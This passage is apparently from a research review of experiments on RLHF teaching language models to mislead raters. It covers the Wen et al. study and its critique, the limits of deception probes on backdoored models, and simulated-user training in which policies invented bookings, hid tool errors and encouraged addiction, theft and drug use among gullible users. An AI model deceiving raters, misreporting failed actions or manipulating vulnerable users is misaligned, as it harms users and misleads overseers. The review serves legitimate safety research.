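Other experiments give reason to doubt that the effect would shrink if raters had longer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies that used hard two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each discussed four questions with a chatbot whose own answers were right 75% of the time. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question and were 71% accurate, slightly worse than the chatbot. In the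 second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again right 75% of the time, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes and were 73–74% accurate. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were 73% accurate.

More worryingly, participants became *more* confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. Recchia and colleagues think that people raised their confidence in a conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it. The two studies differ in participants, models and web access, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of time. But 20 minutes was not enough to correct participants' wrong first impressions.

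*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) randomly assigned 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision from a set of conflicting documents. Participants could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began without the chatbot but did little for those who had it from the start. Raters check answers rather than write essays, but they always have the AI's output from the start, so they may also gain little from more time.

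An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning raters 3, 10 or 30 minutes to evaluate outputs from before and after training. If the gap in false positive rates between the two sets of outputs closed at 30 minutes, this would show that training had taught the model to exploit raters' haste. If the gap remained, giving raters more time would not solve the problem.

### Pay and stated confidence

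Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts. Reading raters got $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, regardless of how confident they said they were. For programming, pay depended on stated confidence:

| Rater's stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $2 |

This schedule is not a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to earn the most by stating their true confidence. If $q$ is the probability that a rater's verdict is correct, claiming certainty earns $1 + 8q$ dollars on average, claiming 75% earns $2 + 2q$, and admitting doubt earns 2. A rater who has no idea whether a program works therefore expects $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting doubt. Claiming certainty is the best choice whenever $q$ is above one sixth,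 so it is always the best choice for a rater who picks the likelier verdict, whose $q$ is at least one half.

The experimenters knew this. They wanted to discourage raters from hedging, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. This limits what one can conclude from their finding that, after training, reading raters accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence and programming raters accepted more wrong programs with 75% confidence. The programmers who chose 75% were giving up money, so they either had not worked out the pay schedule or cared about more than pay.

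The schedule also affects the main measure, the false positive rate. Only confidence above 50% counts as approval, so a penalty for "unsure" leads some doubtful raters to approve. The same schedule applied to both models, so this distorts each model's rate more than the change between them.

A quadratic payment rule would fix the problem. Suppose a rater gives a probability $p$ that the program is right and receives $9 \times (1 - (p - o)^2)$ dollars, where $o$ is 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rater who is 75% sure the program is right then expects $7.31 for reporting 75% and $6.75 for reporting 100%.

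The effect of pay on raters' accuracy is unclear. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the first wave of participants earned a flat $17.50 per question, and the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Half of each wave received AI-written suggestions on what to research. In the first wave, participants with suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), and in the second wave the difference disappeared. But the second wave was smaller and had different instructions, so the bonus may not explain the change. In their other study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

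### Which people do the rating

Wen and colleagues used a trial of ten items to screen both groups of raters. For reading, they hired 45 people and dropped ten, mainly for low accuracy and for agreeing blindly with the model. For programming, they hired 20 and dropped ten for carelessness or for cheating, such as submitting verdicts that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Screening leaves better raters than the original pool, but it does not necessarily make the effect of training look smaller. Someone who approves everything has a false positive rate of 100% both before and after training, so removing such people makes an increase easier to see. In an unscreened crowd, the rate might start higher and rise less.

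Expertise helps to very different degrees. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders of AI-written mathematical proofs were 90.4% accurate on proofs that two people graded. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments. They also revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a correct assessment (17%) as after seeing a wrong one (21%), so even an expert who notices a problem may not act on it. An experimenter would therefore judge these experts differently depending on whether the experiment counted revised ratings or asked the experts if they agreed with the assessments.

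Experts also have habits that a policy could exploit. Only one of the ten experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) set out to check whether the citations in AI answers were correct. Most of the others would have missed invented citations unless they happened to notice the error.

Raters also change with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people from Prolific check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. Unassisted accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of people. An experimenter who collected verdicts on the starting model first and on the trained model months later could mistake this improvement for an effect of training. In two rounds, Jain and colleagues guarded against this by running a new unassisted group at the same time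 as the assisted ones.

Raters' prior beliefs also affect the results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, the judge first gave a correct verdict and then heard a single AI advocate argue against it for three rounds. Mainstream judges kept the correct verdict in 39.5% of these sessions, and sceptics kept it in 60.9%. Both groups heard the same model with the same kind of instructions, so a false positive rate depends on the raters as well as the model.

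### Blinding, repeat viewings and sample size

Wen and colleagues did not tell raters which model had produced an output, and they assigned items at random. A rater who knew that an answer came from the "improved" model might trust it more, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the label as well as the effect of the model. Blinding is probably never complete, because raters can learn to recognise a model's style, but style is part of what training changed.

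Each rater saw a question only once, because a rater who saw it again might remember the passage or have already worked out the answer, and so would be better informed when judging the second model. As a result, different people judged the two models' answers to the same question. Random assignment stops differences between raters from favouring either model, but they still add noise.

An illustrative calculation shows how much noise to expect. Suppose two models both get the same 80 questions wrong, and raters accept 45% of one model's answers and 70% of the other's. If all 160 judgements are independent, the standard error of the difference is

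$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{80} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{80}} \approx 0.076$$

or 7.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference then runs from about 10 to 40 points.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more lenient than others. Assume that 35 raters share the 160 judgements, about 4.6 each, and that judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. If each rater sees only one of the models, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (4.6 - 1) \times 0.1 \approx 1.36$, and the standard error rises to about 8.8 points. If every rater judges both models equally often, a lenient rater raises both acceptance rates, so the leniency cancels out of the difference and the standard error is only about 7.2 points.

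Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions in each set-up that both models answered wrongly. By the simple formula, their increases of 18 to 24 points are between 2.7 and 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. Having the same raters judge both models does not cancel differences in how susceptible each rater is to the trained model in particular. These differences average out fairly well across 35 raters but may not across the ten in the programming experiment, so that result deserves less confidence than the size of its effect suggests.

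Comparing two training procedures is harder than detecting an effect this large. If one procedure led to a false positive rate of 50% and another to 45%, an experiment would need about 1,560 wrong outputs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the judgements were independent.

Adding raters per item only partly substitutes for adding items. When there is a gold label, a second verdict on the same question adds less than a verdict on a new one. A Google study, reported by The Decoder, found that one to five raters per item are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, but it used data on toxicity and offensiveness, where people disagree for good reasons and the spread of opinion is itself of interest. Pooling verdicts also changes what the experiment measures. In the first round run by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were 75.1% accurate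 and majority votes were 80.6% accurate, so a policy that misleads single raters may mislead a panel less often.

### Giving raters help

If training makes wrong answers harder to recognise, developers could respond by helping raters. The most readily available help is the policy's own argument, but it may be of little use. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the standard error of the difference is over four points, so the reasoning may have slightly lowered accuracy, slightly raised it or had no effect.

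Zhu and colleagues also tested an open model, Tulu 3.1-8B, at different stages of its training, with language models as raters. They looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that these raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. When the raters also saw the model's reasoning, they rejected 72% of such answers before preference training with DPO and 60% afterwards. Wen and colleagues found a change in the same direction with human raters, using a different model, task and training algorithm. The Tulu result is weaker evidence because the raters were not human and because each figure covers the errors the model made at that stage, which after training may have been mostly hard ones.

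Whether a second AI system helps raters depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using about 72 people per group and sentences on which their fact-checking model was unsure. Search results with quoted evidence improved accuracy when the model's own verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than people with no help. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy.

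Giving raters evidence they can check also seems to help in legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the documents in each case improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than a quarter.

Another approach is to have people judge critiques of an answer instead of the answer itself. A different group, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 annotators and a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question. On school mathematics, annotators were 66% accurate when they solved the problems themselves, 83% when they compared two people's solutions and 91% when they compared two critiques of those solutions. Each step took about 15 minutes. The gain nearly vanished when an AI model wrote both the solutions and the critiques for harder problems.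 Annotators were then 69% accurate with the solutions, 70% with the critiques and 66% with critiques of the critiques.

None of these experiments in assisting people used outputs from a policy that had been trained against the assisted raters. Planted errors and ordinary mistakes are easier to catch than errors that survived training because raters missed them, so an assistant that helps raters catch planted errors and ordinary mistakes may fail on the errors that survived. A testbed for assistance would therefore have to train the policy against raters who use the assistant, then measure the false positive rate.

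## Was an honest answer possible in those experiments?

Training can make a model more accurate only if the model has enough information to work out the right answer and the source of reward has enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If either lacks that information, training can improve only the model's persuasiveness. Approval may then rise without correctness, but only because the experiment left no other way to raise it.

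In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues met neither half of the condition. They published their critique as a LessWrong post in December 2025 and then in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper.

### The condition in numbers

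Suppose a policy can work out the answer to a share $q$ of two-option questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

If $q$ is small, accuracy stays near 50% however good the reward is, unless the wording of the questions gives the answers away.

If the reward model receives the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, equally fluent arguments for the right and wrong options get the same score on average. Correctness is then uncorrelated with the reward, so training neither increases nor decreases it, but a confident tone or an invented quotation may still raise the score.

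A reward model without access to the passage can still indirectly favour correct answers, because a policy with access to it will usually find better quotations to support them. Withholding most of the passage from the policy as well largely removes this advantage.

### What the code showed

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment and first reran the reading task with the general reward model. They reproduced the published training curves, in which the proxy reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting policy in the published code already chose B 88.5% of the time. A policy that always answers B is right about half the time if the correct letters are balanced, and it argues for B whatever the passage says.

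They suspected that truncation was the cause. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and truncated versions of each story and asked whether the truncated one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. By the formula above, a policy that guessed on all of those validation questions could reach at most 57% accuracy. The original policy started at about 52%, so honest training could have added roughly five points.

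These percentages are estimates, because GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story only 92–95% of the time. The prompt also asked whether the shortened text settled the answer *unambiguously*, so a policy might beat chance on some questions that GPT-4o counted as unanswerable.

The reward models received none of the story. Chandna and colleagues write that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these features of the set-up. That is slightly too strong, because the paper's table of training data lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive a fragment of it, so readers could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

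In the programming task, the code allowed 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues report that this cut short about 35% of prompts, but where they describe how they checked, they report roughly 30%. They added an end marker to every problem description and counted how often it was cut off. They do not explain the difference between the two figures, and they describe a method only for the lower one. By either figure, the policy received most problems in full, and a shortened problem may still be solvable.

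The 384-token output limit suggests another explanation for why the trained policy's wrong programs were so hard to read. If longer programs fail their tests, training rewards compact code whether or not raters struggle to read it.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy saw | About a tenth of the passage | About a tenth of the passage | The whole problem in 65–70% of cases |
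| What the reward depended on | Question, options and argument | Question, options and argument | Results of two simple tests |
| Rerun with the problems fixed | No | Yes, without human raters | No |

### The rerun with the full text

For their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They switched from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B because the average passage exceeds Llama-2-7B's limit of 4,096 tokens. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer instead of after, and wrote new prompts describing a checker that marked each quotation as genuine or not. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

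An appendix to the critique gives a steeper rise, from 36% to 70% during training. Accuracy that far below 50% on two-option questions probably means that many responses contained no usable answer, and Chandna and colleagues report that early in training the policy often ran out of tokens before reaching one. Part of the rise would then come from learning to finish within the token limit. Comparing the final figure with chance is safer. A policy that knew the answers to 44% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 72%.

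They then ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but restored the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The full text therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, which strongly supports the information condition.

The same ablation counts against another claim by Chandna and colleagues, that missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment. They define reward hacking as a rising proxy with falling correctness, but correctness did not fall in the ablation even though the text was missing. So the base model or the prompts must have mattered too. They acknowledge this and conclude that the original result is fragile.

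Their definition is also narrower than the concern that raters will be misled. If the proxy rises while correctness stays at chance, the policy may well be learning to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Only human raters could establish whether this happened, and the rerun had none.

This is its most important limitation. Chandna and colleagues also tested only one of the three set-ups, and they changed the base model along with the prompts. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and their budget did not cover an ablation that separated the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

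After corrected training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing they were. If raters accepted 70% of these wrong answers, as they did after training in the original experiment, about 20% of all outputs would be both wrong and accepted. Before training, when 51% of answers were wrong, the figure would be about 24%, using the original experiment's 47% acceptance rate for wrong answers. Raters would therefore be misled slightly less often, even though wrong answers had become much more persuasive. The rerun shows that RLHF with a general reward model can improve correctness on this task, but not whether it also makes the remaining errors harder to spot.

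### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answered in a section published with the LessWrong version. They say that popular reinforcement-learning software often truncates its inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the long contexts available to the leading laboratories. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Earlier experiments on debate had also used this form of weak supervision. They also point out that they never prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive, and never explicitly rewarded deception. They call intentionality "a spectrum" and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

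The defence of truncation is weak. Truncation may be common, but a developer who cut documents to a tenth of their length would end up with a policy that guesses, and would probably notice the guessing on any task with known answers.

The argument from weak supervision is better. Many real raters approve answers about documents they have not read, and an ordinary reward model can't look anything up. But the study's human raters could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward model represented a rater who never opens it. As Chandna and colleagues note, the judges in the earlier debate experiments had other help, including a tool that certified genuine quotations. Without the passage or such a tool, a reward model cannot penalise an invented quotation that sounds right.

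### Does the gold-label control answer the charge?

The best evidence that the training pipeline worked is that correctness rose in the control run on gold labels. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that their implementation of RLHF was sound. The rise does make a broken optimiser unlikely, and it suggests that the policy had at least something to learn. But if the passages in that run were as short as those in the others, there was little room for improvement on the reading task.

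The control cannot show that the reward models had enough information, because it replaced them with a perfect source of reward. Chandna and colleagues would predict its result, because training no longer favours persuasion once the reward depends on the truth. Wen and colleagues blame imperfections in the proxy, which is compatible with the critique. A reward model may be imperfect because it has learned people's biases or because it was not given the passage, and the control does not separate these causes. A reward model fitted to the same human verdicts, but with the passage among its inputs, would have helped to separate them.

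Raters' reactions to the control models also need careful interpretation. Raters judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions, and their approval rose slightly or fell. On the reading task, training had not rewarded the arguments, so they were mostly unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure", which counts as withholding approval. Raters accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the policy argued badly, so this control is a poor stand-in for honest training.

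The programming control is more informative. Rewarding programs for passing every test raised correctness, and raters became more confident and better calibrated. If the same token limits applied, honest improvement was possible despite them. The programming proxy also partly met the information condition, since a correct program always passes the two simplest tests and many incorrect programs fail them. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect. So the critique weakens the programming result least, but that result rests on only ten raters.

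### Unintended and induced misleading

The dispute matters because it bears on what Wen and colleagues said was new in their work, which is that the misleading behaviour was unintended. They call such behaviour unintended if neither the reward, the fine-tuning data nor the prompt deliberately steers the model towards it. They argue that researchers in earlier studies induced the behaviour by telling the model to deceive people, training it to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, or building a reward that was easy to hack. A sceptic can dismiss such results as models doing what researchers trained them to do.

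Chandna and colleagues would move the experiment into the induced category. That seems wrong if "induced" means that someone set out to produce a misleading model, because there is no sign that anyone did. But an unintended flaw can still be unusual, as any bug is, and results obtained with it may not carry over to ordinary training.

The reply also implicitly concedes that the pipeline was not simply standard practice. It describes the flaws in the reward models as part of the design and the study as a model organism, meaning a model built to exhibit a particular failure. The paper had presented its pipeline as standard practice, in contrast to a study whose rewards were designed to be hackable. Other researchers accepted that description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that appeared before the critique, cites the general-reward result, in which correctness fell by 1.8 points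 while approval rose, as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines. The evidence that the illusion is inherent in those pipelines was never strong, and the reply weakens it further.

### A probe that caught one kind and missed the other

Wen and colleagues also used the distinction to test a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its output. Researchers at Anthropic had used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded a model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a generic question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, was above 99%, compared with 50% for guessing.

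Wen and colleagues built a similar probe using the question of whether the model was a helpful AI. To improve it, they trained a small neural network on the activations, tried many settings and layers, and reported the best score. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing at distinguishing their own trained model's wrong outputs from its right ones. They conclude that a detector that catches deliberately induced misleading behavior may miss misleading behavior that arises unintentionally.

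That is a fair warning, but the reason for the failure is unclear. According to Anthropic, a sleeper agent's activations very prominently represent whether the prompt will trigger the bad behaviour, but Wen and colleagues' model had no trigger. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) go further and question whether a model with a backdoor deceives strategically at all. It may have only a conditioned reflex, like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea of what its owner will believe. If so, the high score was not evidence about detecting strategic deception.

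There may also have been nothing in the trained model for the probe to find, because a policy that cannot see the relevant passage usually lacks the information to tell that its answer is wrong. The information condition therefore affects tests of lie detectors as well as tests of training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that tests of lie detectors need models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they assert. They trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning. On these models, detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65, compared with 0.81–0.85 when the base models were prompted to lie. Since probes can also fail on models that believe their answers are wrong, the chance-level result cannot show whether Wen and colleagues' policy was lying or mistaken.

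Smith and colleagues suggest changing what a model is told about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. One could tell the trained policy that the reader will check every quotation. If it invented quotations just as often, that would suggest a habit left by training, while a sharp drop would suggest that it takes the reader's beliefs into account.

### Which findings stand

Flaws in the training code don't invalidate the measurements of human error, because real people judged the outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones after training. The reading result is rather surprising, because a policy trained against a reward model that never saw the passage learned to write arguments that misled people who could consult the passage. This is evidence that exploits can carry over from a proxy to human raters, which is the step in the argument that no theorem proves.

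The inference to ordinary RLHF is much weaker. Correctness on the reading task had almost no room to rise, so its staying flat does not show that training favours persuasion when accuracy can also improve. Accuracy improved a great deal in the one set-up that Chandna and colleagues corrected. Finding out which flaw mattered would take four runs with the same base model, one for each combination of full or shortened passage for the policy and passage or no passage for the reward model. Human raters would need to evaluate all four.

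Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

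## Experiments with simulated users

OpenAI has documented one such case. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings alone cannot be determined from this case.

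To isolate the effect of user feedback, experimenters would have to train a model on that feedback alone. With real people, that would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might be learning to harm them. Williams and colleagues avoided this by simulating the users with language models.

### The training loop

Before training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, each with a message from a user and sometimes notes on the user's background. No situation comes up twice in a run, so the policy has to learn strategies that work in general. Each round of training has four steps:

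1. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes one or two replies to each user in a fresh sample.
2. A second model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs up and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs down. The experimenters discard the rest.
4. KTO makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The updated policy starts the next round.

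The reward takes account of how sure the rating model is. If that model gives probability $p_k$ to the rating $k$, the reward for a reply is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

minus a small penalty for length. A reply that the model would rate 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4 earns 7.4, and swapping the two probabilities raises this to 7.6. Williams and colleagues used this indirect method because models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs up or down only occasionally.

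Ten of every 160 conversations therefore count as thumbs up and ten as thumbs down, however satisfied the users are. In the first rounds, the safety-trained policy almost never encourages anything harmful, so the ten best replies may be only the least discouraging ones, and training moves the policy towards them. This probably explains how random sampling could lead to extreme behaviour within a few rounds.

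Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulates the user in three of the four environments. In the fourth, action advice, Williams and colleagues found its ratings too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. In most runs, the policy and its rater start as copies of the same model, so some of what the policy learns may earn higher ratings from Llama than it would from people.

### Four environments

| Environment | Variants | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
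|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including drinking, theft and violence | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Events, flights, hotels, restaurants | Replies that mention no error, although the booking tool always fails | To invent a booking, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 8, including gambling and skipping medication | Later replies, if the user took a risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risk so that the user takes it |
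| Political questions | Liberal, conservative, socialist, alt-right | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wanted to be told she could take medicines from work and sell them. The trained policy called this a temporary loan and told her to keep the inventory straight so nobody would notice.

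Booking assistance is the clearest case of misleading a rater, since the user approves because they believe a booking exists. It closely resembles the case of hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' theory. The policy's instructions said that users cannot see errors and would not know about one unless told. They also prohibited giving ticket details that had not come from a successful search. A policy that invented a booking therefore broke its instructions, while one that just did not mention the error came close to following them.

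Action advice is the only environment in which the policy gains by changing what the user does. The user is unsure about trying something, such as online bingo. After the policy replies, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decides whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good time and tend to rate the next reply higher. Williams and colleagues admit that this link between harmful acts and later ratings is unrealistic.

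In the therapy-talk and political-question cases, the user may get the agreement they wanted without forming a new false belief, which is closer to flattery than to deception. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for all four cases, and call users gameable if a model can win their approval by harmful means.

### Targeting a small minority

In the runs described so far, every user was gameable. That is plausible for booking, since customers can't see the tool fail, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable and non-gameable users in therapy talk to test for targeted manipulation, where a policy manipulates only the users likely to reward it and treats the others properly.

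The two groups differed in their background notes and in how they rated replies. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. In the overspending variant, the rating prompt for gameable users stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while the prompt for the others stated that the user wanted the chatbot to tell them not to overspend.

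Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank. It probably depends on the number of gameable conversations in the training data rather than their share, and a service with millions of users would collect many from even a very small minority.

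Williams and colleagues tested a policy trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same simulated user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was afraid of falling asleep at work. Only the notes describing him differed. The policy told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as over-dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

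For these two replies, the policy also wrote out its reasoning first. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely mentioned exploiting a weakness. This is weak evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the prompt had pushed the policy to keep justifying its goals.

### Taking away the cue

The word "gullible" practically tells the policy whom to manipulate. To check whether the result depended on it, Williams and colleagues ran four more versions with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

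- **Clear messages.** They removed the notes but left fairly obvious hints in the user's own message. The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- **Ambiguous messages.** They removed the notes and made the messages hard to tell apart. The policy struggled when it had one reply and succeeded when it had two.
- **Identical openings.** Only the conversation itself could reveal the user's type. The policy behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.
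- **Favourite colour.** The notes mentioned only hobbies and possessions, with red things for gameable users and blue things for the rest. Again the policy learned faster than it had with "gullible".

The colour version is the most convincing because it also addresses a flaw in the measurements. GPT-4o-mini, which judged harm, counted encouragement of milder habits such as overeating as harmful only when its input showed that the user was gullible. The judge could therefore have caused part of the gap between the groups in the original experiment, but not in the colour version, where the notes mentioned only colours. The same flaw capped measurable harm at about 85% in these versions, so 75% is close to the maximum.

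None of the four versions combined a weak cue with a rare target, which is a much harder problem. Suppose that encouraging a gameable user gains as much reward as encouraging any other user loses. The policy should then encourage only users who are more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. If only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users.

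In a later experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model could not tell which ones. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, using the community's verdicts as gold labels. The original model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training.

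The increase occurred across all groups of authors. It was 11 points for at-fault authors who asked for an honest answer, nearly the same as the 13 points for those who made no request. But when users stated their goal during training, or the system prompt included it, the policy mostly limited its leniency to authors who asked for validation. It judged at least 96% of them not to be at fault, whether or not they actually were, and became stricter with the others.

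So a tiny minority is dangerous mainly when the policy can recognise it. If the slope that Zhang and colleagues measured also holds for small shares, a 2% minority that the policy cannot recognise would raise wrongful endorsement by less than one point. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

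### Other models and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Gemma-2, Google's open model, up to 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour again increased significantly, although the team had tuned these runs less carefully. The result therefore extends beyond Llama and very small models, but every model they trained is small by current standards.

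Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, since some theorists expect manipulation to be worst when a model can influence someone over a long time. Training became unstable, and harm did not rise much beyond its level with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimiser. If they are right, the runs are not evidence that long conversations are safe or that models manipulate people gradually.

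### Why standard tests missed it

Existing tests may not catch such a policy. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer, and the second checks whether its feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive when the user likes the piece or wrote it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Scores often did not change even when every user in training had been gameable. When 2% of the users in therapy-talk training were gameable, scores no longer differed from the original model's.

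One explanation is that the test prompts lack the notes describing a user as gullible, so a policy that misbehaves only when it sees those notes will behave normally on the test. Adding the notes to the test prompts would be an easy way to check this. Poor generalisation is a less likely explanation, because the harmful behaviour carried over to new variants of each environment and sometimes to other environments, as when a policy trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

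The tests may also measure the wrong thing. In the hidden-goal runs by Zhang and colleagues, the policy became more lenient with everybody, not just in response to a cue, yet scores on standard tests barely changed. One test counted a warm reply as validating even if it told the author that they were at fault. Similarly, OpenAI's offline evaluations of its GPT-4o update generally looked good, and none of its pre-release checks tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

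### Did the prompts write the weakness in?

Williams and colleagues argue that harmful behavior can emerge even if only a small minority of real users resemble their simulated ones, because training will teach the policy to target that minority. This applies to real services only if some users reward harmful replies, the policy can identify those users, and real feedback shapes the policy as strongly as simulated feedback does.

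The experimenters wrote the simulated users' behavior into the prompts, so that behavior is an assumption of the experiment rather than a finding. Gameable users reward encouragement to overspend because their rating prompt describes them as wanting it. In booking assistance, the rating prompt includes the line "the user doesn't like errors", and the tool fails every time.

The experimenters chose both the share of gameable users and the strength of their preferences, so the experiments cannot establish how common exploitable feedback is. They do establish that when feedback is exploitable, even a simple training method can quickly produce a policy that exploits it, despite safety training, and that restricts the harm to the users who reward it. No prompt told the policy to talk customers out of their trips or to treat people who like red differently, and its safety training should have made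 it reluctant to encourage theft. The testbed is also useful for comparing training procedures, because each can be tested on the same exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues used it this way to test filters and added safety data, with mixed results.

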